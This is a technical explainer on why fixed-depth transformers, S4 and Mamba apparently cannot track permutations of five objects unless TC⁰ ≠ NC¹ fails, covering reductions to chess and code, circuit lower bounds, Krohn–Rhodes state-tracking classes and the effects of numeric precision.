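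A circuit that is right on two-thirds of random words could therefore be turned into one that solves every word. The new circuit would scramble the word many times in parallel, run the original circuit on each scrambled version, multiply each answer by the matching hₙ⁻¹, and take the most common result. With enough repetitions, one set of random choices works for all words of a given length, and a non-uniform circuit can have that set built in. So if non-uniform TC⁰ does not contain NC¹, every fixed-depth, log-precision transformer gets more than a third of random S₅ words wrong at infinitely many lengths.

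### Chess, code and coins

A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a solver for the second also solves the first. Merrill and colleagues reduce S₅ to following a game of chess. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. The five pieces play the part of the balls, and the five squares are the positions. Black exchanges the pieces on a8 and c8 in six moves:

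1. a8 to a7
2. c8 to c6
3. a7 to c7
4. c6 to a6
5. c7 to c8
6. a6 to a8

White replies to each black move by moving a piece back and forth between a1 and b1, so after twelve moves only the two black pieces have changed places. Every black move runs along a row or column, and rooks and queens can both move that way, so the same list works whichever pieces are on a8 and c8. Similar lists swap any other pair.

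Even permutations are enough for the words in Barrington's proof. Each can be written as exactly four swaps, adding a swap and its reversal where needed, so each becomes 48 chess moves. At the end, the rook is on a8 exactly when object 1 is back in position 1. All the moves are legal, but under the rules of chess the game would soon be a draw by repetition.

The reduction depends on writing each move as a source square and a target square. Standard notation names the piece, as in "Qc6" for a queen or "Rc6" for a rook. Writing the game in standard notation would require working out which piece is on c8 at each moment, which is the tracking problem itself. Standard notation would also make the question easy in this position, because Black's last move beginning with R shows where the rook is. Merrill and colleagues therefore claim hardness only for source-target notation, and add that standard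 notation may make tracking easier.

Composing permutations translates almost directly into code. The program starts with a list of five values, and each swap is one line, such as `x[1], x[3] = x[3], x[1]`. It has no loops, conditions or function calls, and the model must predict which value it prints from the first place in the list. A model that could predict the output of arbitrary Python programs would have to predict the output of these too.

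In the coin story, the people are the positions, the coins are the balls, and each swap is a trade. The wording matters as much as the notation does in chess. If the story instead named the new holder each time the odd coin moved, the last sentence mentioning that coin would give its holder, and a single attention head can find that sentence. Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster's 2023 entity-tracking test also involves objects changing places, but according to Merrill and colleagues, its format is not NC¹-complete. The circuit bound would therefore not explain a low score on that test.

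The three reductions apply to worst-case inputs. Ordinary chess games and novels contain far fewer than thousands of deliberate exchanges, and a model could follow nearly all such games and novels correctly without solving S₅.

### How close are the known lower bounds?

As of early December 2026, no one has proved or refuted TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described proving superpolynomial lower bounds for general TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem, and noted that no strong bounds are known even at depth three.

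More is known at depth two. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) constructs a problem for which depth-two threshold circuits need almost n³ wires, even if they are right only slightly more than half the time. But the problem is in Eᴺᴾ, a class far more powerful than NC¹ that allows exponential time and instant answers to questions in NP.

For larger depths, the standard result is a 1997 theorem by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks, which shows that a depth-d threshold circuit needs about n^(1+1/cᵈ) wires to compute the parity of n bits, where c is about 2.41. The bound weakens quickly with depth. At depth 5 the exponent is about 1.012, so for a million input bits the bound is about 1.2 million wires. The word problem of S₅ needs at least as many wires as parity, because a circuit that solves it also computes parity if each 1 in the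 input is replaced with a fixed swap and each 0 with the identity.

Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that a modest improvement on these numbers would be enough to establish the superpolynomial bound that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ requires. According to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, it would be enough to prove the same kind of bound for an NC¹-complete problem with every c above 1, at all sufficiently large depths. With c = 1.5, for example, the formula gives about 6.2 million wires at depth 5 instead of 1.2 million.

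The word problem of S₅ shows why a weak lower bound on circuit size would be enough to separate TC⁰ from NC¹. Suppose the two classes are equal, and that a circuit of depth 10 could multiply a word of n permutations with n³ wires. Multiplying a million permutations directly would take 10¹⁸ wires. It takes fewer wires to cut the word into short blocks, multiply each block with its own small copy of the circuit, and repeat the process on the products. Each round leaves a shorter word, so the next round can use longer blocks with the same number of wires.

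| Round | Permutations left | Block length | Wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 million |
| 2 | 100,000 | 31 | 96 million |
| 3 | 3,226 | 175 | 97 million |
| 4 | 19 | 19 | 7,000 |

The new circuit has depth 40 and fewer than 300 million wires. In general, each round uses about n^(1+δ) wires, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. So δ shrinks exponentially with depth, and a circuit of depth d has about n^(1+1/cᵈ) wires for some c above 1. The constant c depends on the starting circuit and approaches 1 as that circuit gets deeper or larger. A lower bound for one particular c can rule out only some of the possible starting circuits, so Chen and Tell need a lower bound for every c above 1.

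Eric Allender and Michal Koucký showed in 2010 that a seemingly weak lower bound would prove TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The bound is that evaluating Boolean formulas takes n^(1+ε) wires at every constant depth, where ε is a single fixed number above 0 and can be as small as 0.001.

It is unclear whether the gap is small in any useful sense. Parity is in TC⁰ and has circuits whose wire counts follow the same kind of formula, so its lower bound cannot be raised enough to close the gap. A proof must therefore use a property of S₅ that parity lacks. *TC0 wires* lists no improvement on 2.41 up to August 2026, for parity or for any NC¹-complete problem.

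Proving lower bounds also faces a general obstacle, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called the natural-proofs barrier. Many lower-bound proofs identify an efficiently testable property that most functions have but no function with small circuits has. Such a property would distinguish random functions from those in TC⁰. But Moni Naor and Omer Reingold found functions in TC⁰ that, under unproved cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If those assumptions hold, a superpolynomial lower bound for TC⁰ requires another kind of proof.

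### What changed in autumn 2026?

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, one must assign true or false to n variables to satisfy a list of three-variable conditions. Under ETH, any algorithm for 3-SAT would take at least 2^(δn) time for some fixed δ above 0. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, give the new running time as 2^(O(n/√log n)) when the number of conditions is proportional to n.

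This algorithm has no direct bearing on the word problem for S₅, which takes only linear time on an ordinary computer. The open question about S₅ concerns parallel time. The algorithm does lead to lower bounds, through a method that Ryan Williams developed. A fast enough algorithm for satisfiability lets a machine guess a small circuit and check it quickly. If certain very hard problems had small circuits, this would solve them faster than a known theorem permits, so they cannot have such circuits. Chukhin and colleagues report that some problem in Eᴺᴾ needs on the order of n√log n gates. This is the first bound for that class that grows faster than n, but the class is much larger than NC¹ and the bound is far from superpolynomial.

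In *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, Wu and Wang (2026) extend the method to circuits with some symmetric gates, which are gates, such as threshold gates, whose output depends only on how many inputs are 1. For n inputs, their bound applies only to circuits with up to about c·n/log n such gates, where c is a small constant, whereas a TC⁰ circuit may have any polynomial number.

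Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reported that on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic independently published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The typical hard case is the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to plus. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, no arithmetic circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps polynomial in the matrix's size.

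An arithmetic circuit has to compute the right polynomial for every input. A Boolean circuit only has to output the right bits, and it can work on the individual bits of numbers to do so. Lower bounds for arithmetic circuits therefore don't carry over to Boolean ones. Chukhin and colleagues prove that either some problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time needs Boolean circuits of nearly the maximum size, or a version of VP ≠ VNP is true, or both. Since VP ≠ VNP is now a theorem, their result gives no information about Boolean circuits.

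Another November result does apply to threshold circuits. Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication contains a lower bound for checking whether a list has duplicates. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, any Boolean circuit for this needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some constant a above 0. Ordinary gates can imitate a threshold gate, and the number required is proportional to its number of wires, so threshold circuits of every depth need about that many wires. But n^(1+ε) eventually exceeds n(log n)ᵃ for every ε above 0, so the bound is weaker than the one Allender and Koucký need. Checking for duplicates is also the wrong problem, since a constant-depth circuit can do it by comparing all pairs at once.

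The refutation of ETH raises the question of how much to trust TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Both are claims that something cannot be done, and the main evidence for both has been that nobody had managed it. ETH was not a fringe belief. Paturi, who had proposed it with Impagliazzo, said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he was surprised, although Williams had publicly doubted it for years. The decades without a constant-depth circuit for S₅ should now count as somewhat weaker evidence for TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ than they did before.

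But ETH was a much more precise claim about running time, and a saving of √log n in the exponent was enough to refute it. A comparable saving for S₅ has been known for a long time. About log n permutations take up only O(log n) bits, so a polynomial-size lookup table can multiply them all in one step. A tree with blocks of this length needs only about log n/log log n levels instead of log n. This is far from refuting TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which would take a constant number of levels. VP ≠ VNP, which was also a claim about broad classes, turned out as most researchers expected. TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ still looks more likely true than false, but the impossibility results for transformers on S₅ should be stated as conditional on it.

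If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, the conditional theorem would no longer apply to transformers. Transformers might still fail on S₅, because they probably cannot perform every TC⁰ computation.

### What holds without the conjecture?

The S₅ result depends on the conjecture only for models that can count. For some weaker transformers it needs no assumption, because anything that solves S₅ can also compute parity, by the translation into swaps given above, and no AC⁰ circuit can compute parity. This rules out hard-attention transformers and softmax transformers that store numbers in a fixed number of bits and round after every addition, since both kinds are in AC⁰.

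Some problems much harder than composing permutations are unconditionally beyond log-precision transformers. A machine with logarithmic memory can evaluate any uniform TC⁰ circuit, but it provably cannot solve every problem solvable with polynomial memory. So no fixed-depth, log-precision transformer can decide, for all inputs, whether a logical formula with alternating "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers is true. This argument doesn't extend to state tracking, because the S₅ word problem needs very little memory. Merrill and colleagues observe that no problem in polynomial time is known unconditionally to lie outside TC⁰.

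*Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, 2024) does not rely on circuit classes. It studies how decoders, the transformers used in most language models, compose L functions, each given in the input as a table of values. In a decoder, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The paper proves that for any constant L, a decoder with L layers needs vectors whose size grows like some fixed power of the input length n. With one more layer, exponentially smaller vectors are enough.

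The proof treats the model as several parties communicating, each of whom holds part of the input. Each additional layer adds a round of communication, and the size of the vectors limits how much information the parties can exchange per round. Counting this communication gives a bound that holds even if each party has unlimited computing power, so the proof does not rely on any conjecture about circuits.

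Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem concerns composing a fixed number of functions whose tables grow with the input. The S₅ word problem instead requires composing a growing number of permutations, each acting on five objects. The theorem shows that L layers are too few to compose L large functions, but it leaves open whether some fixed number of layers could compose any number of small permutations.

Extending such a proof to S₅ may be difficult. With enough blank tokens added to the input, fixed-depth transformers can compute everything in TC⁰, so an unconditional proof that they fail on S₅ would also prove TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* identifies a similar barrier for feed-forward networks with binary outputs and bounded-precision weights. Without blank tokens, a transformer has only n vectors of O(log n) bits in each layer, and a proof that used this size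 limit might succeed without also proving TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

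## Which kinds of state tracking stay within reach?

Much ordinary state tracking is simpler than the S₅ test, such as following a program that sets a constant, overwrites a variable or increments a counter. State-tracking tasks can be sorted by difficulty using an algebraic theorem from 1965, which shows that every finite monoid can be built from a few kinds of basic parts. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, only one of those kinds is out of reach for constant-depth threshold circuits.

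### Four kinds of assignment

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* matches the parts to four ways of changing a variable.

| Update | Example | Basic part | Class of monoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | write-once bit | r-trivial |
| Overwrite | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | flip-flop | aperiodic |
| Self-increment | `x = x + 3` | counter modulo a prime | solvable |
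| Swap | `x, y = y, x` | non-commutative simple group | general finite |

The write-once bit has two elements, 1 for "nothing yet" and 0 for "written", and 0 times anything is 0. The flip-flop has three elements, "do nothing", "write a" and "write b", and the product of a sequence is its last write. A counter adds numbers modulo a prime p, so the light switch is the counter with p = 2. With a swap, the new value of x depends on what another variable holds.

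Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved the theorem behind this table. It says that a cascade of flip-flops and simple groups can simulate any finite monoid, using only simple groups already present in that monoid. In a cascade, the first part reads the inputs, and each later part reads the inputs and the current states of the parts before it. For example, two light switches can count modulo 4 if the first flips at every input and the second flips whenever the first was on. A simple group is one that does not break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number does not factor into smaller numbers. The commutative simple groups are the counters modulo a prime.

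The classes follow from which parts a monoid needs, and each also has a direct definition:

- A monoid is r-trivial if write-once bits are enough. Once the running product has changed, no later update can bring it back.
- It is aperiodic if flip-flops are enough. Repeating any update x eventually has no further effect, so xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹ for some n.
- It is solvable if flip-flops and counters are enough. Every group inside it is then a solvable group.

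Each class contains the ones before it, and the general class contains all finite monoids. Swaps among four or fewer variables are in the solvable class because S₂, S₃ and S₄ are solvable groups, but swaps among five or more are only in the general class. A Rubik's Cube is also outside the solvable class, because its moves can produce any even permutation of the eight corner pieces.

A monoid's word problem is in AC⁰ if and only if the monoid is aperiodic, since any other monoid contains a counter modulo a prime, which AC⁰ circuits cannot implement. The word problems of solvable monoids are in TC⁰, and those of non-solvable monoids are NC¹-complete.

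Much of this literature discusses regular languages, which are the yes-or-no questions about strings that a machine with finitely many states can answer. For these, the match with AC⁰ needs a small correction. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) cite the exact condition, quasi-aperiodicity, in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. A machine that checks whether a string of a's has even length must alternate between two states, so its monoid is the light switch. But each circuit handles only one input length, so its answer can be fixed in advance. The length no longer determines the answer once the input may include updates that do nothing, as it may in a word problem.

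### Three objects, two counts

Two counts are enough to solve the word problem for S₃, the smallest non-commutative group, even though the order of the swaps matters.

If the positions are numbered 0, 1 and 2, every rearrangement sends the object in position x to position εx + s modulo 3, where the sign ε is 1 or −1 and the shift s is 0, 1 or 2. The 2 × 3 choices give all six members of S₃. A swap has ε = −1, and its shift is the sum of the two positions modulo 3. For example, swapping 0 and 1 sends x to 1 − x, which leaves position 2 unchanged because 1 − 2 = −1, which equals 2 modulo 3. Moving everything one place along has ε = 1 and s = 1.

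Let Pₖ be the product of the first k signs. It is 1 if the number of swaps so far is even and −1 if it is odd. Applying n updates in order sends an object from position x to

Pₙ(x + P₁s₁ + P₂s₂ + … + Pₙsₙ) modulo 3.

The table works through four updates.

| Update | Sign | Shift s | P so far | P × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 0 and 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Move all one place along | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
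| Swap 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap 0 and 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The last column adds up to −4 and the final sign is −1, so an object that starts at position x ends at −(x − 4), which equals 1 − x modulo 3. Objects 0 and 1 have swapped places, and object 2 is back where it started. Following each object through the four updates gives the same answer.

The order of the updates affects the result only through the signs, which depend on whether the number of swaps is even or odd. In a transformer, one attention head can count the swaps up to each position, and the feed-forward network can turn that count into a sign and multiply the shift by it. A second head adds the signed shifts, and another feed-forward step takes the remainder modulo 3 and applies the final sign.

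Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, explain the method with a car on a circular track that can advance or reverse direction. The car's direction is a parity count of its reversals, and its position is a signed sum of its advances. With three places on the track, these moves generate the group S₃. Their construction uses four layers, one for each count and one for each change of sign.

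Larger solvable groups need more counts, taken one after another. S₄ needs four, modulo 2, 3, 2 and 2, which multiply to 24, the number of members in the group. At each stage, the network uses the earlier results to relabel the inputs so that their order no longer matters. Liu and colleagues show that 3 log₂|G| layers are enough for any solvable group G with |G| members, so S₄ needs at most 13.

With S₅, the method completes only the first stage. The network can track whether the number of swaps is even or odd, but the remaining group, A₅, is simple and not commutative, so the method cannot split off another count.

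### The constant-depth shortcut theorem

One more step, a subtraction, lets a model combine counters with overwriting. Suppose a variable that counts modulo 3 goes through `x = 1`, `x += 2`, `x = 0`, `x += 2`, `x += 2`. One attention head sums only the increments, which gives 6. Another finds the most recent write, `x = 0`, and copies the running total at that point, which was 2. Subtracting that total removes the increments made before the write, so x is 0 + (6 − 2) = 4, or 1 modulo 3. The same step works with any group in place of the counter, because every element has an inverse.

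Liu and colleagues use this step and the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to prove their main result. If a machine has q states and its updates form a solvable monoid, then for each input length T, some transformer with O(q² log q) layers gives the machine's state after every update. They call such a transformer a shortcut because its number of layers depends on q and not on T.

For q states, the general construction has an explicit bound of 3q² log₂ q + 7q layers, or 124 for four states. The bound on the width of its feed-forward networks includes the term q^(2^q), which is about 4.3 billion for four states. The theorem establishes that depth need not grow with the length of the input, but it gives little indication of how large a practical network would be.

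Some machines can need far fewer layers. Liu and colleagues consider a walker on a line of n places who steps left or right and stays put when blocked at either end. Two attention layers are enough for any n. They compute the last time the walker was at an end, then add up the steps taken since to get the current position. The updates form an aperiodic monoid, so very shallow solutions are not limited to write-once tasks.

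Unless TC⁰ = NC¹, a constant-depth transformer with log precision and polynomial width cannot simulate a non-solvable machine. If depth can grow with log T, transformers can simulate every finite-state machine. Liu and colleagues say the smallest non-solvable machine has 60 states, but they count each element of A₅ as a state. A machine that tracks one object through five positions has only five states, and its updates can still generate all of A₅.

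A more serious limitation is that the theorem provides a different network for each input length. The feed-forward networks get wider in proportion to T, because they store the remainder of every total that could occur. The weights in the head that finds the latest write also grow, roughly as T log T, because position makes only a small difference to its scores and softmax needs a large difference to put nearly all the attention on one position. So this does not yet solve the word problem in the stricter sense, which requires one model for all lengths.

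### One model for every length

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that, for any given solvable monoid, a single log-precision transformer can solve the word problem using averaging hard attention, an idealisation also known as saturated attention.

One attention layer can track a flip-flop. Each write gets a higher score than any "do nothing" instruction, plus a small bonus that increases with position. The latest write therefore has the highest score, and hard attention selects it however small the margin, so the weights don't have to grow with sequence length.

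A counter modulo p takes eight layers. The network must compute the remainder of a running sum, and an earlier result by Merrill and Sabharwal provides a seven-layer block that computes remainders. But at position i, this block handles only numbers up to i, while the sum can be as large as (p − 1)i. The network therefore counts separately how many inputs equal 1, how many equal 2, and so on, because none of these counts can exceed i. It finds the remainder of each count in parallel and combines the results with feed-forward steps. S₃ needs a counter modulo 2 and another modulo 3, for a total of 16 layers. Liu and colleagues' construction uses four, but the same 16 layers work for every input length.

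These transformers solve the word problem of every solvable monoid, and this does not depend on any conjecture. Because they are in TC⁰, they solve no other word problems if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

The theorem covers only tasks with finitely many states, but these transformers can also do some tasks outside that class, such as finding a majority. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) reported that nobody had a complete description of what such models can compute.

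### Softmax with a fixed number of bits

Transformers can recognise far fewer languages when their precision is fixed. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that fixed-precision softmax transformers recognise exactly the languages with r-trivial monoids. Averaging hard attention has the same power at fixed precision, so it needs higher precision to handle every solvable monoid. Li and Cotterell assume that the model has no positional encoding (information about where each token stands) and that each position attends only to earlier ones.

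The limit comes from rounding. Attention weights add up to 1, so when a head spreads its attention evenly over many positions, each weight becomes too small to represent and rounds to 0. This makes it difficult even to check whether an "a" has appeared before the current position, because a head that attends to earlier a's fails when there are too many.

Li and Cotterell solve this with a second head in a later layer. The table shows an extreme case, where weights round to 0 whenever a head splits its attention between two positions.

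| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input is a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head detects an earlier a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head detects an earlier marked position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head detects something | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails at positions 4 and 5, where there are two earlier a's. The third row marks each a at which the first head still worked. Only a few a's can be marked, so the second head can find them without its weights vanishing. The last row is correct everywhere.

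Questions of this form are enough to follow write-once variables, but not variables that change more than once. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Hard Attention*, explain why by comparing hard attention that breaks ties toward the leftmost position with hard attention that breaks them toward the rightmost. At fixed precision, with the same masking and no positional encoding, the leftmost kind is exactly as expressive as softmax attention, while the rightmost kind can handle all aperiodic monoids. A head that looks for any write to a variable finds the latest one under the rightmost rule, but the first one under the leftmost rule. Jerad and colleagues suggest that positional encodings that favour recent tokens may help in practice because they imitate the rightmost rule.

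Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. On each of the five r-trivial tasks, at least one of 15 runs scored 100%. No run did so on the harder tasks, and the best score for parity was 52.1%. These results fit the theorem, but the mechanism in its proof cannot explain the failures, because the models used 32-bit numbers and the test strings were too short for attention weights to round to 0. Something else must have caused them, perhaps what training tends to find. The positive result for r-trivial tasks is also less certain than it looks, since transformers trained on the StateBench benchmark did not generalise fully even on r-trivial data.

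### Changing the arithmetic

The r-trivial result depends on how the model rounds. Li and Cotterell's model computes the attention weights first and then uses them to average the values. Fast implementations of attention often keep two running totals instead, one of the exponentials and one of the exponentials times the values, and divide only at the end.

*A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) analyses this second method with left-to-right floating-point addition. One total can stop changing while the other still changes. For example, if every exponential is 1, the total of the exponentials gets stuck at 2,048 in the 16-bit format. The total of the values may still be close to 0, so it can go up by 1 and then down by 1. This returns the head to an earlier state, which an r-trivial monoid does not allow.

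Transformers with this arithmetic can go beyond r-trivial tasks but never beyond aperiodic ones. Under an extra assumption about how the layers connect, they can do all aperiodic tasks. Nowak and colleagues also define a modified "sharp" softmax that rules out the effect and brings the limit back to r-trivial tasks.

Mixed precision is another way to stop attention weights from vanishing. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) rounds everything in the model except the sums inside attention and their ratio. The resulting transformers are equivalent to C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier positions with a given property and compare the counts. Such a program can check that a string alternates a, b, a, b, because the number of a's so far must always equal the number of b's or exceed it by one. This task is aperiodic but not r-trivial.

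Yang and colleagues identify exactly which regular languages C-RASP can express and give a test for them that runs in time polynomial in the size of the monoid. C-RASP can express all the r-trivial languages, but not the flip-flop or any counter modulo a prime. Since the flip-flop is aperiodic, mixed precision covers only part of the aperiodic class. The left-to-right model can implement a flip-flop under Nowak and colleagues' assumption, while the mixed-precision model cannot, so rounding can add power as well as remove it.

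| Attention | Precision | Word problems solved | Depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | fixed | r-trivial, and up to aperiodic with some rounding rules | no |
| Softmax | mixed | r-trivial and some other aperiodic ones | no |
| Averaging hard | log | exactly the solvable ones | only for excluding the rest |
| Softmax | log | no more than the solvable ones | yes |

The results for fixed and mixed precision apply to models without positional encodings. Most language models have these encodings, and adding them can change which kinds of state tracking are possible. For instance, an encoding that marks odd and even positions makes it easy to tell whether a string has even length. Nowak and colleagues' proof also no longer holds, because the same token no longer has the same effect at every position.

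The last row of the table gives only an upper limit, and the exact power of log-precision softmax attention is an open problem. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* notes that the AC⁰ bounds for constant precision do not apply to it. The construction for averaging hard attention does not carry over directly, because its flip-flop selects the latest write by a very small difference in score. Softmax turns that into a small difference in attention weight, and a single model for all input lengths cannot keep enlarging its parameter values to compensate. Another construction might avoid this problem, but nobody has yet shown whether log-precision softmax transformers can solve the word problems of all solvable monoids.

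## Why do S4 and Mamba meet the same limit?

Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba are in TC⁰, like transformers. Transformers keep no running state, so their trouble with long lists of swaps is unsurprising. The result is more surprising for S4 and Mamba, which do keep a running state and update it with a linear recurrence. In *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers*, a forerunner of S4, Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2021) argued that linear recurrences of this kind are as expressive as ordinary RNNs. One layer of an ordinary RNN can solve the word problem of S₅, so their argument had suggested that state-space models could solve it too.

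### Unrolling the recurrence

The layer's update is hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ. If the state starts at 0, the first three states are

h₁ = B₁x₁

h₂ = A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃.

In general, hᵢ is a sum with one term for each input so far. The term for input j is Bⱼxⱼ multiplied by every later transition matrix, AᵢAᵢ₋₁…Aⱼ₊₁. No earlier state appears in the sum, so a circuit can compute all n states in parallel.

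As in the proof for transformers, lookup tables can supply the matrices at each position, and threshold circuits can add up the terms. Whether the layer is in TC⁰ therefore depends on the products of transition matrices. There are about n²/2 of these products, each with up to n − 1 factors. The tree of pairs could compute them, but only in logarithmic depth.

The recurrence and the sum agree in exact arithmetic but can differ on a computer, because the recurrence rounds after every step. Merrill and colleagues prove their theorems for the sum and assume that the difference is negligible. This is reasonable because these models usually train with a parallel method but generate text one step at a time, so a model that relied on rounding errors would behave differently in training and generation. But rounding is a non-linear operation on the state, and the theorems do not rule out a recurrence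 that exploits it.

### A matrix that never changes

S4 uses the same matrix A at every position, so each product is a power of A. A circuit can compute a high power without multiplying it out. For example, let F be the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1 1) and (1 0), and let I be the identity matrix. Then F² = F + I. Repeatedly multiplying by F and replacing F² with F + I gives F³ = 2F + I, F⁴ = 3F + 2I and F⁵ = 5F + 3I. Every power of F is a multiple of F plus a multiple of I.

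The same method works for any d × d matrix. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, A satisfies a polynomial equation of degree d, so each of its powers is a linear combination of I, A, A², …, Aᵈ⁻¹. The coefficients for Aⁿ are those of the remainder from dividing xⁿ by that polynomial. In the example, dividing x⁵ by x² − x − 1 leaves the remainder 5x + 3. Threshold circuits can divide polynomials in constant depth, and Carlo Mereghetti and Beatrice Palano used this in 2000 to compute powers of integer matrices. Merrill and colleagues extended the result to log-precision floating-point numbers.

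### A matrix that is diagonal

Mamba's transition matrix depends on the token but is always diagonal. The layer computes it as exp(δᵢA), where A is a fixed diagonal matrix with negative diagonal entries and δᵢ is a positive number that depends on the token. Each entry of the state is therefore multiplied by its own factor between 0 and 1. The larger δᵢ is, the less of its previous state the layer keeps.

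Multiplying diagonal matrices means multiplying their matching entries, so a product of n such matrices splits into products of n numbers, one for each entry of the state. Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved that TC⁰ circuits can compute such products for whole numbers, so Merrill and colleagues first scale the fractions up to whole numbers. For instance, to multiply 0.75, 0.5 and 0.625, a circuit can multiply each by 8 to get 6, 4 and 5, multiply those to get 120, and divide by 8³ to get about 0.234.

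The theorem's method for multiplying whole numbers uses remainders. Modulo 7, the numbers 6, 4 and 5 equal 3³, 3⁴ and 3⁵, so the circuit can multiply them by adding the exponents, which threshold gates can do. The result is 3¹², which is 1 modulo 7 because 3⁶ is. The circuit repeats the calculation for several primes. Dividing their product, 120, by 2, 3, 5 and 7 leaves the remainders 0, 0, 0 and 1, and no other number from 0 to 209 leaves the same four. The hard part of the proof is recovering the number from its remainders in constant depth.

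The calculations between layers are much the same as in a transformer, so a fixed number of S4 or Mamba layers can be computed by a TC⁰ circuit. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no log-precision model of either design can solve the word problem of S₅. Hybrid models that add a fixed number of attention layers have the same limit, because those layers are in TC⁰ too.

### Matrices that do not commute

A swap can also be written as a matrix. Below, P swaps the first two entries of a column of three numbers, and Q swaps the last two. In a product, the matrix on the right acts first.

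| | P | Q | QP | PQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Result for 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 |

QP and PQ are different matrices, so the product shows which swap came first. A product of diagonal matrices cannot show this, because if one has diagonal entries a and b and the other has c and d, the product has diagonal entries ac and bd in either order.

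Multiplying a list of 5 × 5 permutation matrices is the word problem of S₅. A TC⁰ circuit for products of arbitrary matrices would therefore make TC⁰ and NC¹ equal, so the proof cannot cover layers whose matrices vary freely with the token. Merrill and colleagues show that one such layer can solve the S₅ word problem. These layers are still highly parallel. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that circuits with only slightly more than logarithmic depth can simulate any linear recurrence.

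The proof also covers some matrices that are not diagonal. If every transition matrix has the form WDᵢW⁻¹, where Dᵢ is diagonal and W is always the same, then in a product each W⁻¹ cancels with the W next to it. This leaves a product of diagonal matrices between one W and one W⁻¹. The transition matrices are all diagonal in the same coordinate system, so they commute. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) notes that almost any fixed matrix becomes diagonal in suitable coordinates if complex numbers are allowed, so S4's matrix nearly always has this form too.

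### Does depth make up for a linear recurrence?

Gu and colleagues proved that stacked linear layers can approximate the non-linear differential equations that ordinary RNNs also approximate. Their proof allows infinitely many layers, so it doesn't contradict Merrill and colleagues' result, which applies to models with a fixed number of layers.

It uses Picard iteration, which starts with a guess at the whole solution, puts the guess into the right-hand side of the equation, and integrates to get a better one. Each layer carries out one iteration. The non-linear function acts only on the previous guess, which comes from the layer below, so the recurrence inside each layer can stay linear.

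The number of rounds needed depends on the length of time the solution has to cover. For example, the equation x′ = x with x = 1 at time 0 has the solution eᵗ. From a first guess of 1, the method produces 1 + t, then 1 + t + t²/2, and so on. Ten rounds give the value at time 1 correct to seven decimal places, but only 58% of the true value at time 10. A linear recurrence can match a non-linear one if we can keep adding layers, but Merrill and colleagues fix the number of layers before the input length grows, so the two results are compatible.

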